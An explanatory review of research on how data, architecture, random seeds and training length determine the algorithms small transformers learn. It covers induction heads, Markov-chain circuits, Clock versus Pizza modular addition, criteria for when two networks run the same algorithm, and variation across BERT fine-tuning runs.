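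### A positional shortcut and an induction head

Chan, Raventós and their colleagues inferred the learned method from the networks' outputs. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, chose a task simple enough to calculate how the data changes the weights themselves. A special token, the trigger, occurs twice in each sequence. After the second trigger, the network has to output the token that followed the first one. Here # is the trigger and X the correct answer:

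| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequence | a | b | c | # | X | d | e | f | # |
| Test sequence | a | # | X | b | c | d | e | f | # |

In every training sequence, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. If this number is ℓ, the answer is at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3. The answer is therefore always at position (T + 1)/2, so a network can locate it from position alone. In the training sequence above, that is position 5, which holds X.

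Kawata and colleagues call this method the positional shortcut. The alternative is an induction head, which finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it. Both methods get every training sequence right. In the test sequence, where the two numbers differ, the induction head still outputs X, but the shortcut outputs c.

All weights start at zero, so the network initially gives each of the T positions 1/T of its attention. Training on a sequence strengthens two links in the matrix that controls attention. One connects the position of the second trigger to the position of the answer, such as position 9 to position 5. The other connects the trigger to any token that comes right after the same trigger. Both links grow in proportion to 1/T, which is roughly proportional to 1/ℓ.

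If ℓ varies, the training sequences strengthen different positional links, such as 9 to 5 and 11 to 6. But they all strengthen the same link between the trigger and the token after it. The balance between the two methods therefore depends on how the strongest positional link compares with the sum over all sequences. Kawata and colleagues call this quantity the max-sum ratio:

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ (q_ℓ / ℓ)

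Here q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with distance ℓ. The maximum and the sum run over all distances in the data. The table shows the ratio when all distances are equally common.

| Distances in the training data | Calculation | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|---|
| a single distance | 1/1 | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) | 0.48 |
| 10 to 13 | (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + 1/13) | 0.28 |

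The last two datasets each contain four distances, but their ratios differ because short distances count for more. In the dataset with distances 1 to 4, distance 1 contributes almost half of the sum. In the dataset with distances 10 to 13, all four contribute almost equally, so no single positional link stands out.

The number of different trigger tokens matters too. If there are several, each sequence strengthens the link for its own trigger only, while the positional links stay as strong as before. With N triggers, each trigger link has only 1/N of its former strength. Kawata and colleagues proved that there are two bounds, both of order 1/N:

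- If R is below the lower bound, the trained network gives the right answer on every sequence of this type, including those with unequal distances.
- If R is above the upper bound, it fails on some of them.

Doubling the number of triggers therefore requires about halving the ratio. The theorem doesn't give numerical values for the bounds, so it doesn't establish whether a ratio of 0.28 is low enough. Another theorem extends the result to finite training sets if they are large enough.

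Adding more distances can be an inefficient way to lower the ratio. If all distances are equally common, getting the ratio down to at most 0.1 requires every distance from 1 to 12,367, but only those from 10 to 26 if the shortest distance is 10. Because longer sequences take more computation, Kawata and colleagues also calculated which mixture reaches a ratio of 1/N with the least computation. It uses only distances from 1 to N, each with a share proportional to its length. For four triggers, distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data, which lowers the ratio from 0.48 to 0.25.

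The proof relies on strong simplifications. The transformer has a single layer, and since one-layer transformers are poor at this kind of task, the researchers give every position the identity of the previous token. Training consists of one large gradient step for the matrix that produces the output, followed by one for the matrix that controls attention. All weights start at zero, so random initialization cannot affect the result.

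Experiments agreed with the theory. With two triggers and a distance of always 3, the trained attention matrix contained a strong link from position 9 to position 5. With distances from 3 to 8 (a ratio of about 0.27), the positional links were weak and the trigger links dominated. Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way, with random starting weights and a variant of Adam. A wider range of distances again improved accuracy on sequences with unequal distances and reduced the errors typical of the shortcut, but the change was less sharp.

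The one-layer network's weights contained both methods regardless of the training data, and the data changed their relative strength. The two resulting settings give different answers on the test sequence, although one could describe them as settings of a single algorithm.

### Four methods in one small transformer

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a task for which a two-layer transformer can learn four different methods. The training sequences come from Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own table of probabilities. Gibson and colleagues drew K chains at random, trained the transformer to predict the next state, and tested it on both these chains and new ones. K is their measure of data diversity.

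A shorter example with three states shows how the methods differ. Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A.

| Method | How it predicts the next state | Prediction in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting states | by how often each state has occurred | A 4/7, B 2/7, C 1/7 |
| Counting transitions | by what followed the current state earlier | B 2/3, C 1/3 |
| Recall from states | uses the state counts to guess which training chain this is, then recalls that chain's probabilities | the stored probabilities after A |
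| Recall from transitions | does the same with pairs of neighboring states | the stored probabilities after A |

The counting methods also work on new chains. The recall methods work only on familiar chains, but they need fewer observations there to make good predictions.

To find the circuit behind each method, Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector on each connection, one at a time, with its average and measured how much the prediction changed. In networks that counted states, the first attention layer averaged over the whole sequence, and a small fully connected network turned that average into a prediction. Networks that counted transitions developed a two-layer induction head.

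In networks that used recall from transitions, the first attention layer retrieved the previous state, as in an induction head, but the second averaged vectors for all the pairs in the sequence into one summary, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector. The last fully connected network used the task vector and the current state to produce the stored probabilities. When the researchers inserted the task vector from one chain's sequence while the network was processing another chain's sequence, the predictions followed the first chain's probabilities. This is strong evidence that the task vector determines which chain the network recalls. Networks that used recall from states computed a similar vector from state counts instead of pairs.

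All the networks had the same architecture and training procedure, and all started by counting states. The number of chains in the data, K, determined which circuit formed next. When K was below about 94, the networks moved to recall from states and then gradually to recall from transitions. When K was above that, they switched abruptly to counting transitions.

### What sets the boundaries

Gibson and colleagues explain the boundary at 94 as a race. The induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the value of K, but memorizing takes longer when there are more chains. The prediction is approximately a mixture

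prediction = θ × (prediction of circuit a) + (1 − θ) × (prediction of circuit b)

where θ is a weight between 0 and 1. Training raises θ when circuit a predicts better than b. A higher θ also makes a learn faster and b slower, so the circuit that gets ahead tends to win, even if the other would have ended up better.

Two experiments support this account. In one, the researchers slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the data or the architecture. The boundary roughly doubled, so a network trained on 150 chains, for example, would now memorize first. In the other, they gave the last fully connected network the identity of the chain, which made memorizing easier, and the boundary rose tenfold.

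Near the boundary, the outcome depends on the random seed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with K = 94 and different seeds. Some formed an induction head early, others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between.

They also explain why the induction head forms, even though counting states does not obviously require attending to the previous state. Random chains with ten states return to the same state after two steps about 10.8% of the time on average, slightly more than the 10% one might expect. This regularity pushes the first attention layer toward the previous state. When the researchers removed it from the data by redrawing the second-to-last state, that attention grew much more slowly at first. In a simplified model of the network, the time until the switch was proportional to N / log N, where N is the length of the sequences. The formula also held for a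 transformer trained with gradient descent, but it does not cover more advanced optimizers.

There is another boundary at roughly 7,000 chains. Between 94 and 7,000, the networks learned to count transitions but later replaced this method with recall, which has a lower training loss. The transformer lost its ability to handle new chains even though the data had not changed. The time it took for recall to win grew approximately in proportion to

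1 / (7,000 − K)²

According to this formula, a network with 6,000 chains would keep counting transitions 36 times as long as one with 1,000. A network with more than 7,000 chains would never switch to recall. Gibson and colleagues inferred this boundary from the trend because they could not train a network indefinitely. A different measurement put the boundary at about 5,000.

The upper boundary seems to depend on how much the network can store. In a simplified version of the recall circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered the boundary by a factor of ten. Lengthening the task vector raised it roughly exponentially, up to a length of about 100, which is the number of entries in a chain's table. Changing a network's size could therefore change which method it learns.

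Researchers had also seen in-context learning fade in earlier studies. Some of Chan and colleagues' transformers copied labels at first, then relied more on memorized ones as training went on. When Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers on up to about 1,000 tasks, the predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. With M tasks, the predictions came closest after a training time roughly proportional to M^0.47, so four times as many tasks almost doubled the time.

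At intermediate levels of diversity, the data therefore doesn't determine the internal algorithm by itself. Two engineers with the same data, architecture and seed could get different internal algorithms if one stopped training earlier. The length of training is part of the learning algorithm. Betker's condition that a model must train long enough would favor recall, but in these experiments the longer-trained network was worse on new chains.

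### Grammatical rules

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, came a little closer to real language. They trained transformers to turn English statements into questions. A network can learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, which Qin and colleagues call the linear rule. The correct rule, which they call hierarchical, is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" under both rules. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", they give different results:

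- linear: "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- hierarchical: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

All the training questions were ambiguous. The datasets differed only in a second task, where the network had to repeat statements word for word. In one dataset, these statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" above. In another they did not, and a third had no repetition task.

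Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks with different seeds on each dataset, and all of them scored perfectly on new ambiguous questions. None of the networks trained without sentences that have a clause between the subject and verb learned the hierarchical rule. Most of the networks trained to repeat such sentences did learn it, although the sentences contained no information about how to form a question. One likely reason is that a network can predict the verb from the nearest noun if nothing separates the subject from its verb, but has to track the structure of the sentence if a clause can come between them.

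When the training data mixed both types of statement, the outcome depended on the random seed. In some runs, accuracy on the unambiguous questions swung widely during training. In the runs that settled, the networks always ended with one of the two rules, so their accuracy was close to either 0% or 100%.

The variety of sentence structures also mattered, even with the number of statements held constant. When the statements all had interrupting clauses but used fewer than five structures between them, the networks handled familiar structures correctly but failed on new ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

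Earlier work had attributed the hierarchical rule to the architecture or the loss. For example, networks with a built-in tree structure learn it consistently. Qin and colleagues show that an ordinary transformer can learn either rule from suitable data, but this does not rule out effects of the architecture or the loss. They tested the models' behavior on artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 72 words and did not examine the circuits. They caution that the results may not hold for larger models that learn many tasks at once.

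### Language models trained on ordinary text

There is little direct evidence from real language models. A good test would be to train the same model from scratch on very different collections of text and compare the circuits that form, but no published study seems to have done this with large models.

The closest experiment made smaller changes to the data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied four Pythia language models, ranging from 14 million to 160 million weights, whose training data and procedure are public. They estimated how much each training sample contributed to the growth of an induction head. The most influential samples were highly repetitive text, such as computer markup, mathematical formulas and strings of meaningless characters.

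Chen and colleagues then retrained the models with the original settings, seeds and order of samples, but either ignored the most influential samples (at most 10% of the data) or used them twice. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the induction heads, and using them twice made the heads form sooner. The same changes to randomly chosen samples had almost no effect. The models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt rose and fell with the strength of the heads.

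By the end of training, however, the induction heads were about equally strong in all versions. They even started to form when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. Changing the data affected how quickly the circuit developed, but not whether it did. A plausible reason is that ordinary text contains so many repetitions, at so many distances, that removing a tenth of it still leaves more than enough. Such text would be far below the threshold in Kawata and colleagues' theorem, and only a much more uniform dataset would push a model toward a shortcut. Chen and colleagues did not test such datasets, and although they traced influential samples in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, they did not retrain those models.

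*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that similar circuits, including induction heads, recur in language models of different kinds and sizes. The similarity could come from the architecture or the data, since most of these models are transformers trained on large and varied collections of text.

The small experiments can't fill this gap. They suggest which properties of data to look for, but their thresholds depend on the size of the network and the training settings, so a figure such as 94 chains has no direct equivalent for a model trained on the web. Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, says researchers have not yet shown that the numerical results of grokking experiments carry over to the training of large language models. In grokking, a small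 network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data.

Comparing circuits between large models is also difficult. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 136 pairs, each made up of two variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. One task was to complete sentences like "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Anna gave a book to". A circuit that explained a model's answers on one variant often failed to explain the same model's answers on another. So if two models trained on different text appear to have different circuits, the difference might come from the test sentences rather than the training data.

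The DataDecide models, with their 25 datasets and three seeds, would be a good starting point. Researchers could test every model on the same sentences and check whether circuits differ more between datasets than between seeds.

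## When two networks count as running the same algorithm

Some of the transformers that Gibson and colleagues trained on Markov chains counted transitions, while others recalled stored probabilities. The two groups had different circuits and made different predictions on new chains, so few people would object to saying they ran different algorithms. The question is harder when two networks give the same answer to every possible input. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about such a case in modular addition, where a network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. One team concluded that networks trained on the same data had learned two different algorithms, and another later argued that these were the same algorithm.

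### Two ways to add on a clock face

A 12-hour clock adds modulo 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2, the remainder when 14 is divided by 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods a network can use to do this addition. Both place the numbers on a circle, 30° apart, with 0 at 0°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.

The Clock method adds the two angles. The sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and the number at 60° is 2. Another team had already found this method in a small transformer.

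The Pizza method averages the two points instead, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies at 210°, 0.87 of the way from the center to the edge. The midpoints of all pairs whose answer is 2 lie on one line through the center, which runs from 30° to 210°.

| Pair | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30°, 30° | 30° | 1 |
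| 0 and 2 | 0°, 60° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 8 and 6 | 240°, 180° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 3 and 11 | 90°, 330° | 30° | 0.5 |
| 4 and 10 | 120°, 300° | none | 0 |

The midpoints for the answer 3 lie on another line, rotated by 15°. With 12 such lines, one for each answer, the disc divides into 24 slices like a pizza, and the network has to find the pair of opposite slices that contains the midpoint.

The last row of the table shows the weakness of this method. The numbers 4 and 10 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the center, which lies on all 12 lines. The pair 1 and 7 has the same midpoint, although its answer is 8.

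A network gives every candidate answer c a score and outputs the candidate with the highest score. The two methods produce these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between 0 and 1 on the circle, which is 30° on a clock face. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the center. For 8 and 6, it is |cos 30°|, or 0.87. The Clock gives the answer 2 a score of 1 and its neighbors, 1 and 3, a score of 0.87. The Pizza gives 2 a score of 0.87 and its neighbors 0.75, so 2 still has the highest score. For 1 and 7, the factor is |cos 90°|, or 0, so the Pizza gives every candidate the same score of 0.

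The methods also need different operations. The Clock has to multiply to add angles, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Attention makes this possible, since it multiplies one vector by shares computed from another. The Pizza needs only sums and absolute values. A common activation function called ReLU outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so two units can compute |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

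The midpoint's direction is 210°, half the 420° that the network needs. The network can double the angle because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t. In a simple version with two such differences, the scores for 8 + 6 are 0.69 for the answer 2, 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1. Trained networks use more elaborate combinations of the same kind.

### Which method the networks learned

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on modular addition with p = 59. Model A had constant attention, which weighted every position equally for every input. Model B had ordinary attention. In both models, training arranged the vectors for the 59 numbers on several circles, each with its own angle w.

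The researchers measured two properties to find out which method each model used. To measure one of them, gradient symmetry, they computed how a score changes when the vector for *a* changes slightly, did the same for *b*, and compared the directions of the two results. The Pizza starts by averaging the vectors, so both inputs affect the score in the same way, and the symmetry should be close to 100%. The Clock multiplies them, so the effect of each depends on the other. The symmetry was 99.37% in Model A and 33.36% in Model B.

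The other property, distance irrelevance, concerns the score of the correct answer:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

In the Pizza formula, this score depends only on a − b, so pairs with the same difference should have nearly the same score, and the ratio should be low. The ratio was 0.17 in Model A and 0.85 in Model B, so Zhong and colleagues concluded that Model A had learned the Pizza algorithm and Model B the Clock algorithm.

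They also kept one circle at a time and removed the rest. The Pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in Model A's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. With a single circle, Model A got 32.8% of the problems right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. Model B got 100% right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b.

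Model A needs several circles because each one works poorly for some pairs of numbers, and the others compensate. For example, two numbers that are 26 apart lie almost opposite each other on one of its three main circles, where the extra factor is 0.03. The factor is 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two circles, so the model can still use them to identify the answer.

The researchers then trained many networks with a mixture of the two kinds of attention:

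attention = α × ordinary attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

Networks with a low α tended to learn the Pizza and those with a high α the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary moved to a higher α in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues think this is because a wider network has more powerful fully connected layers, while each attention share is still a single number. Some networks may also use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Since the data was the same for all the networks, these results suggest that the architecture can determine which algorithm a network learns.

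Many networks learned neither method. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers on circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks to future work.

The starting weights and the penalty on large weights can also affect the result. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained a very small network with constant attention to add modulo 17, using 100 random starts for each of several penalties. Some runs ended with the numbers in a circle and used the Pizza method. Most ended with a roughly regular grid, in which pairs with the same answer have nearly the same vector sum. With one penalty, none of the 100 runs produced a circle, and with another, 18 did. But these networks made many mistakes. With the penalty that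 produced 18 circles, the circular networks averaged 60% accuracy on new pairs and the others 47%, so the two kinds of network did not even compute the same function.

### The case for a single algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks follow the same method at a more abstract level. The paper compares this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to reconstruct a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 meets both. Since 91 = 7 × 13, a program can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and then combining the results.

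This doesn't work for 59, which is prime. But McCracken and colleagues found that networks do something similar even then. The input to a typical unit in the first layer is a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(2πfa/p + s) + cos(2πfb/p + t)

The frequency f determines which circle the unit belongs to, and s and t shift the waves. Each circle places certain numbers close together. If p = 59 and f = 17, the nearest neighbors of 0 are 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. A unit that responds most strongly when the answer is 0 therefore also responds strongly when it is 7 or 14, so it acts roughly like a detector for multiples of 7. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer only roughly, but several together single out one answer.

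They also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. In their simplified model, each frequency is random and contributes one wave to the scores, as in the Clock formula. A number m of frequencies is enough if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here δ is the required lead of the right answer over every other answer, as a share of the right answer's score, and ρ is the probability of achieving that lead. For p = 59, five frequencies are enough to achieve a 10% lead with 90% probability. For p = 59,000, 11 are enough, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of p. The exact theorem has a similar property, since the number of factors of p is at most the logarithm of p to base 2.

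Experiments supported this account. In transformers and fully connected networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p, whether or not p was prime. With p = 66, which has the factors 2, 3 and 11, the networks learned frequencies that correspond to exact remainders more often than others. The one exception to the logarithmic growth was fully connected networks with a single hidden layer and no trained vectors for the numbers, which learned about p/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or trained vectors reduces the number so much.

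This paper accepts that Clock and Pizza circuits can be very different, but compares them to different implementations of breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a map of linked points. The program visits all the neighbors of the starting point, then all the neighbors of those, and so on. One programmer may keep track of the points with a linked list and another with a queue. The compiled programs can differ considerably, but both carry out breadth-first search.

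Later that year, the same five researchers and two new co-authors argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the Clock does not occur in practice at all. They downloaded two models that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type, and examined all the units of one frequency together. If a network had added the angles, the inputs to these units would depend only on the sum and lie on the edge of a circle. In both models, the inputs filled a disc, as the midpoints in the Pizza method do. The units in both models also responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle. Zhong and colleagues had regarded this dependence on a − b as the distinguishing feature of the Pizza.

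Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which inputs activated each unit most. The results for constant and ordinary attention were nearly the same, although the small difference was statistically significant.

They also trained fully connected networks that receive the vectors for a and b side by side instead of added together. In these, the inputs to the units of one frequency form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with the coordinates

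(cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb)

Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth turns the torus into the disc of the Pizza method. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore regard all these networks as variations on one algorithm that maps a torus to a circle in different ways.

Some of their own results count against treating the two kinds of transformer as identical. They compared the networks' gradient symmetry using a measure that is 0 when two groups have the same distribution, and got 0.78 for constant and ordinary attention. They call such distances small in the text but label this one a "very strong difference" in their table. They also found that a few units in the networks with ordinary attention respond partly to the sum of a and b, as expected from a Clock. The two groups of networks also had different learning rates and penalties on large weights, so attention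 may not be the only cause of the remaining differences.

The evidence suggests that Clock and Pizza networks are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought. But a shared map from torus to circle is weak evidence of a shared algorithm, because any network that places the numbers on circles and adds them correctly must turn two angles into one. At that level of description, saying that two networks run the same algorithm means little more than saying they perform the same task. The earlier comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is more informative because it predicts how many frequencies a network will use.

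### Comparing outputs and comparing steps

Much of this dispute is about how to separate an algorithm from its implementation. Under the simplest rule, two networks run the same algorithm if they give the same output for every input. With p = 59 there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers, so a researcher can check them all, and any two networks that get them all right pass. But a network that had memorized the 3,481 answers would pass too, because this rule doesn't distinguish an algorithm from the function it computes.

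John Morrison, a philosopher at Barnard College, rejects the rule for this reason in *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (2024). He compares doubling a number and then adding 2 with adding 1 and then doubling the sum. The two procedures, 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1), always give the same result, but he wants to be able to say which one a network uses.

A stricter rule requires corresponding parts of the two networks to carry out the same steps. According to Morrison, this is the standard approach among researchers who study circuits and among philosophers. For example, a network that computes 2(x + 1) should have a part that holds x + 1, while one that computes 2x + 2 should have a part that holds 2x. He objects that for most networks nobody has found such parts, and that they may not exist. Even Zhong and colleagues, who describe the Pizza as a series of steps, identify it mainly by the pattern of its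 scores, because the circuits that produce this pattern vary.

There can also be too many matching parts. Suppose a network has two hidden units, one that holds x and one that always holds 1, and its output is

2 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit)

One researcher could say that the network doubles x and adds 2. Another could point out that the two units together hold x + 1, which the network then doubles. Researchers often test such explanations by changing an internal value and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Both explanations pass this test, because raising x + 1 by 1 raises the output by 2, and raising 2x by 1 raises it by 1. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) is about whether the evidence about a network is enough to single out one explanation of how it works, a problem known as identifiability.

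McCracken and colleagues describe a real case involving networks that combine permutations, which are reorderings of a list. One team explained these networks with a generalized version of the Clock. Another team examined networks trained under identical conditions, found circuits based on cosets, which are exact sets like the numbers with the same remainder, and concluded that the first explanation was wrong. Both explanations correctly describe the two-unit network above, so that conclusion would not hold there.

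The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a well-known way to keep such descriptions apart. He distinguished three levels:

- the computational level: what a system computes, and why
- the algorithmic level: how it represents its inputs and outputs, and by what steps it gets from one to the other
- the implementation level: which physical parts carry out these steps

At Marr's computational level, all accurate networks for modular addition are the same. The implementation level concerns hardware, so two networks with identical weights can differ there if they run on different chips. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza is about the algorithmic level. Zhong and colleagues place the difference between multiplying and averaging at that level, while McCracken and colleagues treat it as a detail of implementation. Marr's scheme shows where they disagree, but it can't settle the dispute because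 it doesn't specify how much detail belongs at the algorithmic level.

### Learning speed as a test

Morrison himself proposes looking at how quickly a network learns related tasks. In his example, a network has learned to turn the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It must then learn a new rule, either 4x + 2 or 4x + 4. How many adjustments this takes depends on the algorithm it started with.

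| Original algorithm | Adjustments to learn 4x + 2 | Adjustments to learn 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | one (2x becomes 4x) | two (2x becomes 4x, and 2 becomes 4) |
| 2(x + 1) | two (2 becomes 4, and 1 becomes ½) | one (2 becomes 4) |
| four memorized answers | four | four |

A network that uses 2x + 2 should therefore learn 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, and one that uses 2(x + 1) should learn 4x + 4 faster. A network that has memorized the answers should learn both at about the same speed.

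Morrison tried this with two fully connected networks that had the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. He trained both on the original rule until the loss fell below 0.1, then retrained them on six other rules. Three of these, such as 4x + 2, were one adjustment away from 2x + 2, and the other three, such as 4x + 4, were one adjustment away from 2(x + 1). One network learned the first three faster, and the other learned the last three faster. Morrison concludes that the first network might implement 2x + 2 but does not implement 2(x + 1), and the reverse for the second. If he is right, chance alone can change which algorithm a network learns, even when the data and the learning algorithm stay the same.

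The test can be applied without finding the parts that hold 2x or x + 1, but it makes the algorithm depend on how someone would retrain the network. Two copies of a network with identical weights could count as running different algorithms if one engineer planned to retrain with Adam and another with plain gradient descent, because the optimizer affects which rules are quick to learn. Morrison acknowledges that his definition makes the algorithm depend on the learning rule and the training data, but argues that this is less objectionable than it seems. It is still a serious drawback for someone who wants to know what a finished network does with its inputs.

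The test also needs suitable new tasks. These are easy to find for 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1), but it is not obvious which change to modular addition would require one adjustment to a Clock and two to a Pizza.

### Why there may be no precise definition

The logician Richard Shore asked for a formal definition of "algorithm" that would make clear when two programs express the same one. In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2008), Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that no such definition exists. They consider only ordinary step-by-step programs, but a definition for a wider class that included neural networks would have to work for these programs too.

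One example is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, the modern version takes remainders. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger one until the two are equal. The pair 48 and 18 becomes 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6. This takes more steps but requires only subtraction. Most mathematicians still call both versions Euclid's algorithm.

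Blass and colleagues also argue that whether two programs run the same algorithm depends on why someone is asking. Suppose a program P processes the output of another program Q. The computer can run Q once and store its whole output, which is fast but may take a lot of memory. Or it can run Q again whenever P needs the next character, which takes little memory but much more time. A programmer with a large computer might call this difference an implementation detail, but on a device with little memory, the second version may be the only one that works.

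The most fundamental problem is that small changes can add up to a different algorithm. Suppose a teacher sorts 64 exams by dividing them into stacks, sorting each stack by inserting one exam at a time, and then merging the stacks. If every stack contains a single exam, this is mergesort. If there is only one stack of 64, it is insertion sort, a different algorithm. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to change the algorithm, but enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. Under a precise definition of the kind Shore wanted, if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C, but everyday judgments about algorithms do not follow this rule.

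The mixture of attention that Zhong and colleagues used creates a similar chain. Raising α by 0.01 barely changes the architecture, but a hundred such steps lead from the constant attention of Model A to the ordinary attention of Model B. But the measured properties of the trained networks changed fairly abruptly along the way, so a dividing line at that point would be less arbitrary than one between two sizes of stack.

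### What each criterion implies about architecture and data

The table applies the criteria to two comparisons. One is between models A and B, which had the same training data but different attention. The other is between the Markov-chain transformers that counted and those that recalled, which had the same architecture but different training data.

| Criterion for the same algorithm | Models A and B | Markov-chain transformers |
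|---|---|---|
| same operations in the forward pass | no, because only Model B computes attention shares | yes |
| same output for every input | yes for the answers, no for the scores | no |
| same steps in corresponding parts | disputed | no |
| same abstract method | yes, according to McCracken and colleagues | depends on how broad the description is |
| same learning speed on related tasks | not tested | not tested |

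The claim that an algorithm stays the same when only the data changes is clearly true under the first criterion, which ignores the values of the weights. A defender could also argue that both kinds of Markov-chain transformer use the same abstract method, since both estimate the current chain's probabilities and use them to predict the next state. But such a description is useful only if we can predict something about the networks from it. McCracken and colleagues were able to do this with the approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which led them to expect that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of p. We couldn't predict from the shared description of the transformers that only one kind will do well on new chains.

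Blass and colleagues point out that which differences matter also depends on the purpose. Someone who only needs correct sums can treat Models A and B as the same. An engineer who wants to shrink them by removing circles cannot, because with a single circle Model A fails completely when the two numbers differ by certain amounts, while Model B's accuracy does not depend on their difference. Anyone who wants to use a Markov-chain transformer on new chains needs to know whether it counts or recalls.

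## Whether repeated training on the same data gives the same model

Morrison's two networks had the same architecture and training data, but he concluded that they ran different algorithms because they had started from different random weights. If different starting weights often lead to different algorithms, Betker's claim that models trained on the same dataset end up at the same point is doubtful.

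Betker's claim is about behavior, which can be the same even if repeated training gives different weights. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged, so a layer of ten units has over 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. Researchers can test the claim by repeating a training run with a different random seed and checking on which inputs the two models' outputs agree.

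### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran a well-known early test on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned it 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Every run started from the same trained BERT and used the same examples, but the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT varied.

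On new examples from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 72%.

McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, HANS, which detects models that rely on shared words. Some of its examples swap subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these examples ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, and a model that answers "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second would score 0%.

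The runs gave fairly consistent results on five of the six main categories of sentence in HANS, but varied more on the sixth. McCoy and colleagues suspect that many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and that a network without a strong inductive bias can end up with any of them.

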